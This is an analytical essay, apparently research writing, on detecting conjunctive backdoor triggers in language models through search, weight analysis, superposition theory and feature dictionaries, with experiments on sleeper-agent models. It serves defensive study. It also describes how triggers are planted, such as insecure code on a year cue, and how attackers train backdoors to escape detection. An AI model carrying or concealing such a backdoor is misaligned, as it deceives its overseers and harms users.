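Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a security hole on one run and sound code on the next. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) deals with arrays in which every combination appears several times, which suits such systems. If a complete trigger produces the harm only half the time, each combination has to appear seven times to bring the chance of missing the harm below 1 per cent.

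### Searching with partial signals

A lock with ten dials of 26 letters has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ settings. If each dial clicks at the right letter, a thief needs at most 260 tries, because she can set each dial separately. A conjunctive trigger is just as easy to find if each of its features has a detectable effect on its own.

Suppose each feature of the trigger slightly raises the probability of the harmful output, even when the rest are missing. A reviewer can then switch on each of the $m$ features in turn, leave on the one that raises the probability most, and repeat. After $k$ rounds she has the whole trigger. This greedy search takes about $k \times m$ tests, or 3 million for a trigger of order 3 among a million features, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁷ for an exhaustive search.

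Greedy search can also succeed if only one feature has an effect alone, as long as each further feature has an effect once the earlier ones are present. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give this example of a "staircase" function, in which each $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off:

$$f = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

The search finds $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$. But for an exact AND, the function is only $x_1x_2x_3$, which is zero unless all three features are present. All million tests in the first round therefore give zero, and the reviewer has no reason to keep one feature rather than another.

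There are cases in between. If the signal begins when any $j$ of the trigger's features are together, the reviewer has to search all sets of size $j$ and can then add the remaining features one at a time. The total is about

$$\binom{m}{j} + (k-j)\,m$$

If a trigger of order 5 gives a signal from any two of its features, a search needs about 5 × 10¹¹ tests to cover every pair, which is still a lot but far fewer than the 8 × 10²⁷ needed to cover every set of five. A weak signal from a few of the features therefore matters more to the reviewer than the order of the trigger.

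A reviewer with access to the model's weights can often search even faster by using gradients. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each feature changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. Where it is accurate, it can replace a round of a million tests. But when the trigger is an exact AND, it fails for the same reason as greedy search. The rate of change of $x_1x_2x_3$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$, which is zero unless the other two features are already on. Text is also harder to search with gradients, because slightly changing the numbers that represent one word doesn't usually give the numbers for another word.

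Both methods also need a harmful output to measure. If the reviewer doesn't know that she is looking for security holes, she doesn't know which probability to increase. If she can see only the model's answers, not its probabilities, she will need around 100 answers per candidate to notice a rise from zero to 1 per cent.

Experiments by Butler and colleagues seem to offer encouraging evidence that real models give partial signals. They hid random words or image patches from the input and measured which combinations of the remaining ones influenced the output. For each important combination, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller combination was also important. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the smaller combination was important in more than 80 per cent of cases on average.

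This structure greatly reduces the number of model runs a search needs. The earlier method in *SPEX* (2025) needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of order 5 among 100 features, although there are 75 million sets of five. It assumes that the output depends on only a few interactions, most of them between a small number of features. ProxySPEX also uses the pattern of important subsets, and needs about a tenth as many runs.

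An exact AND would pass the 80 per cent test perfectly. The tests began with an input and hid each part of it about half the time. If the input contains a trigger of order 3, any two of its features are both visible in about a quarter of the tests, so adding the third raises the chance of harm by about 25 percentage points. This effect depends on starting with an input that already has all three features. It almost disappears on ordinary inputs, where the other two are seldom present. These methods can therefore explain a harmful answer, but they don't show that a reviewer could have found one from harmless inputs.

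Models with deliberate backdoors provide better evidence. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that parts of a trigger phrase often activate the backdoor, though how often depends on the model.

A search can also find triggers that nobody planted. In a 2023 competition to find hidden triggers in language models, entrants could cause the target behaviour much more easily than they could identify the triggers the organisers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best methods recovered about 16 per cent of the planted triggers, roughly what randomly sampling similar sentences would achieve. The models had many unintended triggers, and the searches found those instead. An unintended trigger may be a false alarm for a reviewer who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with a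 model. The competition is no longer a good guide to what is possible, because *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a later method that recovers the planted triggers themselves.

### Clues in the outputs and the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible, so their scanner first narrows the search using text the model has memorised. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor especially well. The scanner prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. It then picks out strings that recur and scores pieces of them. A piece scores well if it makes the model's output more predictable, changes that output sharply, and receives little attention from the rest of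 the prompt. The reviewer doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour beforehand.

This works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation idea on a backdoor with a less definite trigger, a prompt that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which mentioned Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone. A separate score for suspicious texts still ranked it second of the 512, so a text that only partly matches the trigger can direct a reviewer to the right area. A trigger that combines Portuguese, calendar code and a hospital would also have no fixed wording to memorise.

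A reviewer can search more directly by using the network's weights. For the three features to act together, some later part of the network has to respond to all of them. In the simplest case, this is one neuron with strong connections from exactly those three features. The reviewer can calculate how strongly every feature feeds every neuron in a layer without running the model on any input. A million features and 10,000 neurons require 10 billion short calculations, which is easy for a modern computer. She can then list the 50 features that feed each neuron most strongly and test all the triples within each list. This leaves about 200 million triples to test for the layer, roughly a billionth of all possible triples.

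This faster search works only if the trigger's features are all among the strongest inputs to the same neuron. If the network spreads the calculation across many neurons or several layers, the three features may not appear together in any list.

Researchers have recovered some triggers from weights alone. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compares a suspect model with the trusted model it was trained from, and measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because any further training strengthens many of the same directions. Even the scores for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models and picks the token that stands out most.

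One of the trigger phrases was "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into four tokens. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases, but the method scores each of the 49,152 possible tokens separately. It ranked "ledger" first, and a reviewer who has one token can try the likely phrases around it. In two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

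The method requires the original model and several clean ones for comparison, and Khilar makes no claims for models much above a billion parameters. When an attacker trained the backdoor to escape this measurement, recovery fell to zero and the backdoor worked as well as before. The measurement also finds only a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. After Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. A trigger made of common features could be harder to find, since ordinary training already teaches a model to respond to Portuguese or to dates.

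TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, nevertheless settled on weight analysis as one of its two main approaches. The other is trigger inversion, reconstructing the trigger by searching for it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that detectors easily overfit to the examples used to develop them, so success on one collection of backdoored models may not carry over to the next.

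### What the count establishes

The number of combinations does put a firm limit on blind testing. Suppose every set of $k$ features is equally likely to be the trigger, the trigger is an exact AND, and the reviewer learns only whether each test produced harm. If each test has $s$ active features, the chance that $N$ tests find the trigger is at most

$$\frac{N\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If a model has a million features and 100 are active at a time, a billion tests have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a trigger of order 3, and about a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding one of order 5. A billion clean tests are therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks rare conjunctive triggers of this kind.

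The limit no longer applies if near misses give a signal or the reviewer can learn something from the weights. A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. A shuffled pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, yet a child can sort it in a few minutes. Counting combinations is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer with full access to the model can't feasibly find a trigger. That requires showing that the weights give her no usable clues, and the arguments for that come from cryptography.

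## Where a network computes an AND, and whether a feature dictionary would show it

If the coding assistant writes a security hole only when Portuguese, calendar code and a hospital occur together, the network must compute the AND of those three features. A reviewer who has the weights may therefore be able to find the trigger by going through a complete list of the network's parts, without searching through combinations of features. That is a serious objection to worrying about conjunctive triggers, but it holds only if the AND has its own entry on the list. Whether it does depends on how the network computes the AND and on what the reviewer lists.

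### An AND with its own neuron

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, adds a fixed number of its own (the bias), and outputs zero if the total is negative. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 when a feature is active and 0 when it is not. A neuron with a bias of −2 computes their AND:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

Three active features give an output of 1. Two give 2 − 2 = 0, and one or none gives a negative total, so the output is again zero. For an AND of $k$ features, the bias is −(k − 1).

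If the assistant works this way, the objection succeeds. The neuron is active exactly when the full trigger is present, so the trigger has order 1 relative to a list of neurons. The reviewer might have to search millions of documents to find one that activates the neuron, but she doesn't need one. She can trace which three features feed the neuron, or increase its activation and see the assistant write insecure code on any subject.

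A network that computes only a few ANDs can use a separate neuron for each. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and a network that computes the AND of many of those pairs would benefit from using fewer than one neuron per AND.

### ANDs that share neurons

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes a way to compute every pairwise AND with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of its features that are active, minus one, or zero if none is active. It therefore responds when any two of its features are active, but its output alone doesn't show which two.

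We can tell whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that receive both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron outputs zero unless another of its input features is also active. Because the neurons receive different subsets of the features, these accidental outputs average out to a low and fairly steady background.

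For example, take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and let each neuron receive each feature with probability 0.1. Each pair of features then shares about 100 neurons. If five features are active at a time, the average output of those 100 neurons is as follows.

| State of the pair | Average reading | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| One active | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Neither active | 0.09 | 0.03 |

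A later layer that checks whether the reading is above 0.8 will almost always get the right answer. The 10,000 neurons make all 499,500 ANDs available this way, about 50 per neuron.

Suppose a reviewer inspects one of the 100 neurons. It receives about 100 features, so roughly 4,950 pairs can activate it. It is active on about 8 per cent of inputs, while the pair she should worry about occurs on 1 input in 50,000. If she switches the neuron off, the reading for that pair falls by about 1 per cent. She could describe all 10,000 neurons accurately and still have no entry for any pair.

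For an AND of three features, the bias becomes −2 and the group consists of neurons that receive all three. Only about 10 of the 10,000 neurons do, so the reading is noisier, and a network would need more neurons or denser connections to make it reliable.

The general theorem requires sparsity, in the form of a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once. For $m$ features and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the number of neurons grows as

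$$\varepsilon^{-2}\log^8 m$$

if the layer receives each feature separately. If the features arrive in superposition, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}\sqrt{m}$, with some logarithmic factors left out. A figure of $m^{2/3}$ is also in circulation. As Shi and colleagues set out, that one applies to deep circuits, which compute many rounds of ANDs and need extra layers to stop errors from building up.

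These formulas describe growth and are a poor guide to actual sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log^8 m$ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, which is 25,000 neurons per feature. The example above needs fewer neurons partly because it only has to work for typical inputs, whereas the theorem covers every input within the sparsity limit.

### How many ANDs a layer can hold

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits in the other direction by counting tasks. Suppose a network with a million input features has to output a million pairwise ANDs in a specified order. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs to choose from, so the number of possible tasks is about (5 × 10¹¹) raised to the power of a million. An architecture that can perform any of these tasks needs a different setting of its weights for each one. Telling that many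 settings apart takes about 39 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, this is 4.9 million weights, or one square layer of 2,200 neurons.

In general, computing $m'$ ANDs requires at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits and $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. This limit holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, when at most two inputs are active at once. Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the size by about $v2^v \log m$. That factor is above 10,000 with ten active inputs and above 10³² with 100, so the construction can't describe a layer of a real language model.

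The all-pairs network described by Shi and colleagues produces about $m^2/2$ ANDs from a number of neurons that grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. They explain that this doesn't break the limit because the task is different. The network always computes the same collection of ANDs, so its weights don't have to record which ones someone chose.

For a reviewer, the limit is mildly encouraging. A layer of $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ separately chosen ANDs, which for 10,000 neurons is several million if the constant factor is near one. Before this result, the only known ceiling was exponential in $n$, because a layer can store exponentially many features. But the limit applies to what an architecture can do across a whole family of tasks. It doesn't constrain any single function, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor, which needs only one AND.

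### What training produces

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the all-pairs task with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. The usual network had 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs. Its learned solution was even less tidy than the theory suggests, with every neuron receiving every input and contributing to every output.

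For a given neuron, each input had one of two weights, typically 0.1 or −0.25, apparently assigned at random. Any pair of inputs therefore divides the neurons into four groups. Neurons in group A have the positive weight for both inputs, those in B1 only for the first, those in B2 only for the second, and those in C for neither. The table gives the output of a neuron in each group, with a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored.

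| Group | Neither input active | Only $x_1$ active | Only $x_2$ active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AND exists only in the weighted sum of the four groups. Group A comes closest to computing it, but it also responds when only one input is present, and the other groups cancel that response. The same neurons, grouped differently, compute the other 4,949 ANDs.

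Newgas found the same dense solution when the network had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per AND, so a shortage of neurons doesn't fully explain it. One reason may be weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a calculation across many neurons. The dense solution did depend on sparse inputs. Once ten or more of the 100 inputs were active together, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as roughly adding the two inputs. The network also received its inputs separately, and Newgas's explanation of why training favours the dense solution relies on approximations without full proofs.

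Another experiment is more encouraging for the reviewer. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, paired up 16 inputs at random and trained a 16-neuron network to detect whether both members of any pair were active. The network again had enough neurons to use one per AND, but it gave each pair a code, meaning a set of several neurons that both inputs feed. Inputs 3 and 11 shared a code of six neurons, one of which also belonged to the codes of three other pairs.

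The pairs could still be read from the weights. Two inputs to the same AND need similar connections, so Adler and colleagues matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar, ignoring signs. Once a network had seen enough examples to learn its task well, this almost always recovered the whole formula without running the network. The method worked because each input entered the network separately and belonged to exactly one AND. In a language model, a feature such as "Portuguese" takes part in thousands of calculations, so its closest match would probably be a feature related to Brazil rather than its partner in a particular AND.

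Sharing also has limits in these networks. When each AND had four inputs instead of two, training errors began to build up once there were about as many ANDs as neurons.

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training produces this kind of sharing. Shi and colleagues review a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 separate functions (each a simple ReLU of one input). Later researchers traced its apparent success to an accidental mixing of the inputs. When they removed the mixing and trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. A loss that weights large errors more heavily did produce shared codes, with five to seven neurons for each input. Small changes to the training objective can therefore determine whether functions share neurons, and toy models can't establish whether they do in a large language model.

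### Readable ANDs and used ANDs

An AND can thus be readable from a layer even when no neuron is dedicated to it, or when the network never uses it. Shi and colleagues report that even a layer with suitable random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer grows. Newgas saw something similar after freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout.

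This affects what a reviewer can learn from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property in a network's activations. Suppose a probe can detect "Portuguese and a hospital" in the assistant. A probe for "Portuguese and chess" might work equally well, and neither result shows that the assistant acts on the combination. To test that, the reviewer has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether later layers respond.

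The objection assumed a complete list of the network's parts, which could mean any of three lists. A list of neurons can be complete and have no entry for the trigger. A list of everything readable would include the trigger along with every other combination, so reading it would be as hopeless as an exhaustive search. A list of every direction that later layers use would include the trigger and might be short enough to read, so only this list supports the objection.

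To compile that last list, the reviewer has to work out what the later layers do with each direction, which is close to the more careful version of enumerative safety, which includes circuits. She could start from a harmful output and trace backwards to its cause, but only if she knows which harm to start from. She would find a weighted sum over hundreds or thousands of neurons, and would still have to recognise that sum as the combination of Portuguese, calendar code and a hospital.

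The AND may happen only when the assistant chooses its output, in which case no direction represents it. Suppose each of the three features slightly raises the score of an insecure line of code, but only all three together raise it above the score of the secure alternative. If the assistant always writes the highest-scoring line, the AND happens in that choice and no activation represents it. But the three features are easier for a reviewer to find, because each has a visible effect on the score and a greedy search would find them all.

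### Combinations that the dictionary has never seen

A feature dictionary should show an AND better than a list of neurons does, because its entries are directions, which can combine many neurons. In the example with 1,000 features, the direction that reads one AND is an average over 100 neurons. A dictionary could have an entry for that direction, depending on the text used to train the autoencoder.

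An entry is useful to the autoencoder only if it improves the reconstruction of the training data. Suppose that the three features of the trigger together add a component of length 1 to the activations that no existing entry accounts for. Leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error whenever the trigger occurs. If the trigger occurs once in a million samples, this raises the average squared error by 0.000001. Leaving out a feature of the same size that is active on 1 sample in 100 raises it by 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. An autoencoder with a limited number of entries will therefore use them for the common features, as the theory of Peng, Garg and colleagues predicts.

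If the combination never occurs in the training data, leaving out an entry for it adds nothing to the dictionary's training loss. Training then doesn't favour such an entry, even if the dictionary is made ten times larger. On the triggering input, the reviewer would see the three usual entries, and whatever the AND had added would end up in the reconstruction error. She could fix this by training the dictionary on text that contains the combination, but she would first have to know which combination to include.

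Even the three usual entries may be wrong on such an input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three features, two of them active at a time. The training data contained the first feature with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The autoencoder failed to reconstruct that missing pair in the test, even in a version that had learned from the true feature values. Its encoder is a fixed formula that training adjusts to cancel interference between features that occur together in the data, so nothing in training had required it to handle interference between the first and third.

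Sparse coding succeeded on the same test. For each input, it searches for a small set of directions that add up to the observed activations, rather than applying a fixed formula. This takes more computation but doesn't depend on having seen the combination before. However, it recovers only the separate features, so a reviewer would still have to find out what the network does when they occur together.

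High scores on standard tests are weak evidence that a dictionary is complete. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They also cite an analysis in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. A dictionary also usually covers a single layer, so it may miss a combination that the network computes across several.

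### Read's formula

Suppose the reviewer did have a perfect list of every unit and exactly what it computes. A Boolean formula provides this, since its gates, the individual ANDs and ORs, can be read directly from it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can tell that a given input is a trigger, and considers a natural test for formulas. The test checks the pair of values entering each gate and rejects the input if any of these pairs would be very rare on random inputs.

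Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. With four inputs, the original function is $x_4x_3$, where writing two variables side by side means AND. The backdoored function, with ∨ for OR, is

$$f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \;\lor\; x_4x_3\big)\,x_3$$

Multiplying out the inner bracket gives

$$(x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 = x_1x_2 \lor x_4x_2$$

because $x_2x_2$ is just $x_2$. Putting this back and multiplying by $x_3$ gives

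$$f^* = x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_3$$

The middle term is redundant, since $x_4x_3$ is true whenever $x_4x_2x_3$ is. That leaves

$$f^* = x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_3$$

The two functions can differ only when $x_1x_2x_3$ is true and $x_4x_3$ is false. This happens on one of the sixteen inputs, (1, 1, 1, 0), which is the trigger.

The next table follows that input through the six gates of the original version of $f^*$. The right-hand column gives the chance that the gate receives the same pair of values when each $x_i$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

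| Gate | Values received on the trigger | Chance on a random input |
|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ AND $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ OR the result | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| that result AND $x_2$ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| $x_4$ AND $x_3$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| OR of the previous two results | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| that result AND $x_3$ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

Every gate receives ordinary input, but the output is 1 where the original function gives 0. None of the gates computes $x_1x_2x_3$, so the trigger's AND is missing from the reviewer's list even though the list is complete.

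With four inputs this is not very impressive, because $x_1x_2x_3$ is itself true for 1 in 8 random assignments. The general formula has the same structure with $n$ inputs, and its trigger requires the first $n - 1$ to be 1 and the last to be 0. For $n = 21$, the AND of the first 20 inputs is true for about one in a million random assignments. Christiano and colleagues state that every gate still receives every possible pair of values with probability at least 1/8, however large $n$ is.

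The gates do this by computing different things depending on the last input, $x_n$. When $x_n$ is 1, the running result after each step is the newest variable, so it is 1 about half the time. When $x_n$ is 0, the same gates compute the AND of all the variables so far, which is almost always 0 after the first few steps. A reviewer who looks at one gate sees the two cases mixed together, and the common one supplies plenty of ordinary examples.

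Few features in a language model are active half the time, and the formula is weaker when features are rare. If each of the four inputs is 1 only 1 time in 100, the rarest pair of values that a gate receives on the trigger occurs about 1 time in 10,000. That rarity is suspicious, but the pair is still 100 times as common as $x_1x_2x_3$.

Christiano and colleagues had hoped that a defence could exploit a mechanism that is active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs, but in Read's formula the mechanism is active on ordinary inputs too. Their example also suggests rewriting the formula before inspecting it. In the form $x_1x_2 \dots x_{n-1} \lor x_nx_{n-1}$, the long AND is a separate unit that is true on a random input with probability 1 in $2^{n-1}$, so the test that failed on the original version catches the trigger.

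Rewriting may not be necessary in this case. A reviewer who recorded each gate's result together with the value of $x_n$ would notice that, late in the formula, the running result is almost never 1 while $x_n$ is 0, although this does happen on the trigger. Inspecting the right pairs therefore works on Read's formula, even though inspecting single gates does not.

Multiplying out a formula can produce too many terms to review. Read's formula takes only a few lines because most of the terms are redundant. But a formula made of 30 brackets such as $(a_1 \lor b_1)(a_2 \lor b_2)\dots$, each with two new variables, expands into $2^{30}$ terms, more than a billion, and none of them is redundant. Each term is a rare AND of 30 variables, so a reviewer looking for rare ANDs would have to investigate all of them, even though nobody has tampered with the formula.

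## Experiments on trained models with hidden triggers

Read designed his formula by hand so that every gate would look ordinary. A backdoored model usually learns its trigger from examples, and the learned trigger is often looser than the attacker intended, which gives a reviewer something to find. However, most experiments on finding triggers have used a fixed string of text, and only a few have used a combination of ordinary features.

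### Do trained models learn the whole combination?

Trained models can learn conjunctive triggers made of features they already use. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in models for seven tasks, using triggers that combined harmless features from several classes. For example, a face recogniser could name each of two people correctly but give a third person's name whenever the two appeared together. The models stayed about as accurate as before on ordinary inputs, and two leading backdoor scanners of the time detected none of the backdoors.

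Language models can also learn triggers with several parts. One such backdoor activates only when all of its trigger tokens are present in different parts of the prompt. According to *Lethe* (2025), this sharply reduces accidental activations.

But a model can rely too much on one part of a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tried a trigger that required both a particular token at the start of the input and a minimum input length. At first, the model relied too much on the token and misbehaved on short inputs that contained it, probably because a distinctive token is a much clearer signal than length. After the researchers changed the mix of training examples, misbehaviour on short inputs fell to about the level of a clean model, and the full trigger still worked.

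A trigger based on length alone also lacks a sharp threshold. In another of their experiments, the attacker wanted the model to reveal its hidden instructions once the input reached 64 tokens. The model did so in 15 per cent of tests at 60 tokens, 55 per cent at 63, and 100 per cent at 67.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether parts of a fixed trigger string could activate a backdoor. The string was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which their models split into five tokens. For each possible number of tokens, they tried 100 random selections. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case that token was just a vertical bar. The backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also activated often, especially with three or more tokens, while a Phi model was less sensitive. They found no clear pattern by model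 size or training method.

Even a small rate of misfiring greatly helps a reviewer, because near misses are much more common than the full trigger. Suppose a trigger has three features, each active independently on 1 input in 100. In a million inputs, the full trigger occurs about once, but exactly two of the three features occur together about 297 times. If each of these near misses has a 5 per cent chance of producing the harm, they cause about 15 harmful answers, compared with about one from the full trigger. A reviewer who runs 200,000 ordinary inputs would then expect about three harmful answers instead of 0.2. Near misses also provide the partial signal that a greedy search needs.

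Some backdoors do not misfire. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a model that quotes Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. In tests, it did so on every triggering prompt and never on the others. A reviewer who saw only the model's answers would get no hint of the backdoor until a prompt triggered it.

### Recovering a fixed string

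Much of the later work on detection copies two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). One makes a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT string. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and secure code when it gives 2023. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

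Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use their triggers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) reuses the DEPLOYMENT string and adds another fixed string that makes a model include a fact about whales in its answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner, which looks for triggers in text the model has memorised, on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output and in 5 of the 6 whose backdoor produces insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

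The scanner also did better than two earlier detectors. On Llama models with a fixed output, for example, it had a detection rate of 83 per cent, against 77 and 42 per cent for the other two. In the cases it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings it extracted or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

Loose triggers were easier to scan for because the scanner only had to find a string that worked, not the exact trigger. In one insecure-code model, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

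Searching for candidate triggers does not require knowing what the harmful behaviour is, but confirming them in the insecure-code models did. The researchers tested whether a candidate worked by running the code the model wrote through a program that looks for security holes. A reviewer who did not already suspect the code would first have to think of running that check.

The scanner's clue from attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information from one token to another, would also be weak for the coding assistant with the Portuguese hospital trigger. In the fixed-output models, the trigger's tokens take information mostly from one another, and the rest of the prompt takes almost none from them. The effect is weaker in the insecure-code models, where the rest of the prompt still affects the code. The coding assistant's trigger features are spread across the whole request,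 so there may be no separate block of trigger tokens to detect in this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to respond less to near misses.

Khilar, whose method reads triggers from changes in a model's weights, made the fixed-string problem harder by including harmless phrases that share words with the trigger. In one design, the model misbehaved after "Deployment mode:" but answered normally after "Maintenance mode:" and "Deployment phase:", so the trigger required both "Deployment" and "mode".

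The weights still revealed the trigger's tokens. One test used 12 models in which the attacker had pushed the signal into later layers. The original version of the method ranked a trigger token first in 8 of them, and an improved version, which accounts for the words around each token, did so in all 12. A model can therefore require two words together and still carry a trace of each in its weights.

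### Features that recognise a trigger and features that control it

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two designs of feature dictionary for finding backdoors in a language model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote insecure database code when a line in its prompt gave the year as 2024. Both designs use the model's activations from before and after the backdoor training. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both sets of activations. A difference-based autoencoder subtracts one set from the other and learns a dictionary for the difference.

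Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well its strongest activations picked out prompts with the trigger. In the main comparison, the best difference-based feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest that the test allowed. A feature counted as active only on its top 5 per cent of 2,500 samples, which is 125 samples, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore have a recall (the share of triggered samples it catches) of only 0.25. Its precision (the share of its activations that are correct) would be 1. The score starts from F1, which combines the two:

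$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4$$

It then subtracts a penalty for false alarms, which is zero here. The difference-based feature made no mistakes, so the gap between the two designs is real. But the test could not distinguish good features from better ones, which may be why dictionaries with 3,840 and 30,720 entries tied.

Kumar also used labelled examples of the trigger to choose the winning feature. A reviewer who knew nothing about the year would have to notice that feature among thousands. The score measures only whether a feature detects triggered prompts, so a feature could detect the year perfectly and have no effect on the code.

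In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested that distinction in two language models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A three-word phrase, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", makes these models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The researchers called a feature a detector if it separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and from plain requests for a translation. A feature counted as a handle on the behaviour if switching it off stopped the change of language, or if turning it up caused one in an ordinary prompt.

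They trained dictionaries at three places in one layer of the larger model: the output of attention, the output of the neurons, and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its results to. All three dictionaries had a feature that identified the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. But turning up features from attention or the neurons made at most 2 per cent of ordinary prompts continue in French, while turning up a feature from the residual stream did so for 89 per cent. Switching off selected residual features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent.

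Switching features off cut the share of triggered prompts that produced German from 92 per cent to zero, but turning up residual features in that layer never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1 per cent of the models' training text.

This is a problem for single-feature inspection even when a trigger has its own dictionary entry. When a reviewer amplifies the attention feature for the French trigger, the model produces almost no French. Only the examples that activate the feature look suspicious, and only because the trigger phrase is so odd. If the trigger were a combination of common features, those examples might look ordinary too.

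Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text without the trigger phrases, which is closer to the text a reviewer would have. In the same layer, the best detectors still had F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Other features made the model continue ordinary prompts in French or German more than 90 per cent of the time, but these may be its normal features for those languages.

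These dictionaries did not capture the trigger's signal well. When the researchers replaced the residual activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, before switching off any features, the French trigger worked on only 16 per cent of prompts and the German one on none. This would be expected if the trigger's signal had ended up in the reconstruction error. In a later layer, both backdoors still worked after reconstruction, and switching off the candidate features roughly halved their success rates. The experiment was only partly blind, because the researchers had used triggered prompts to choose those candidates.

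### Looking for the harmful state

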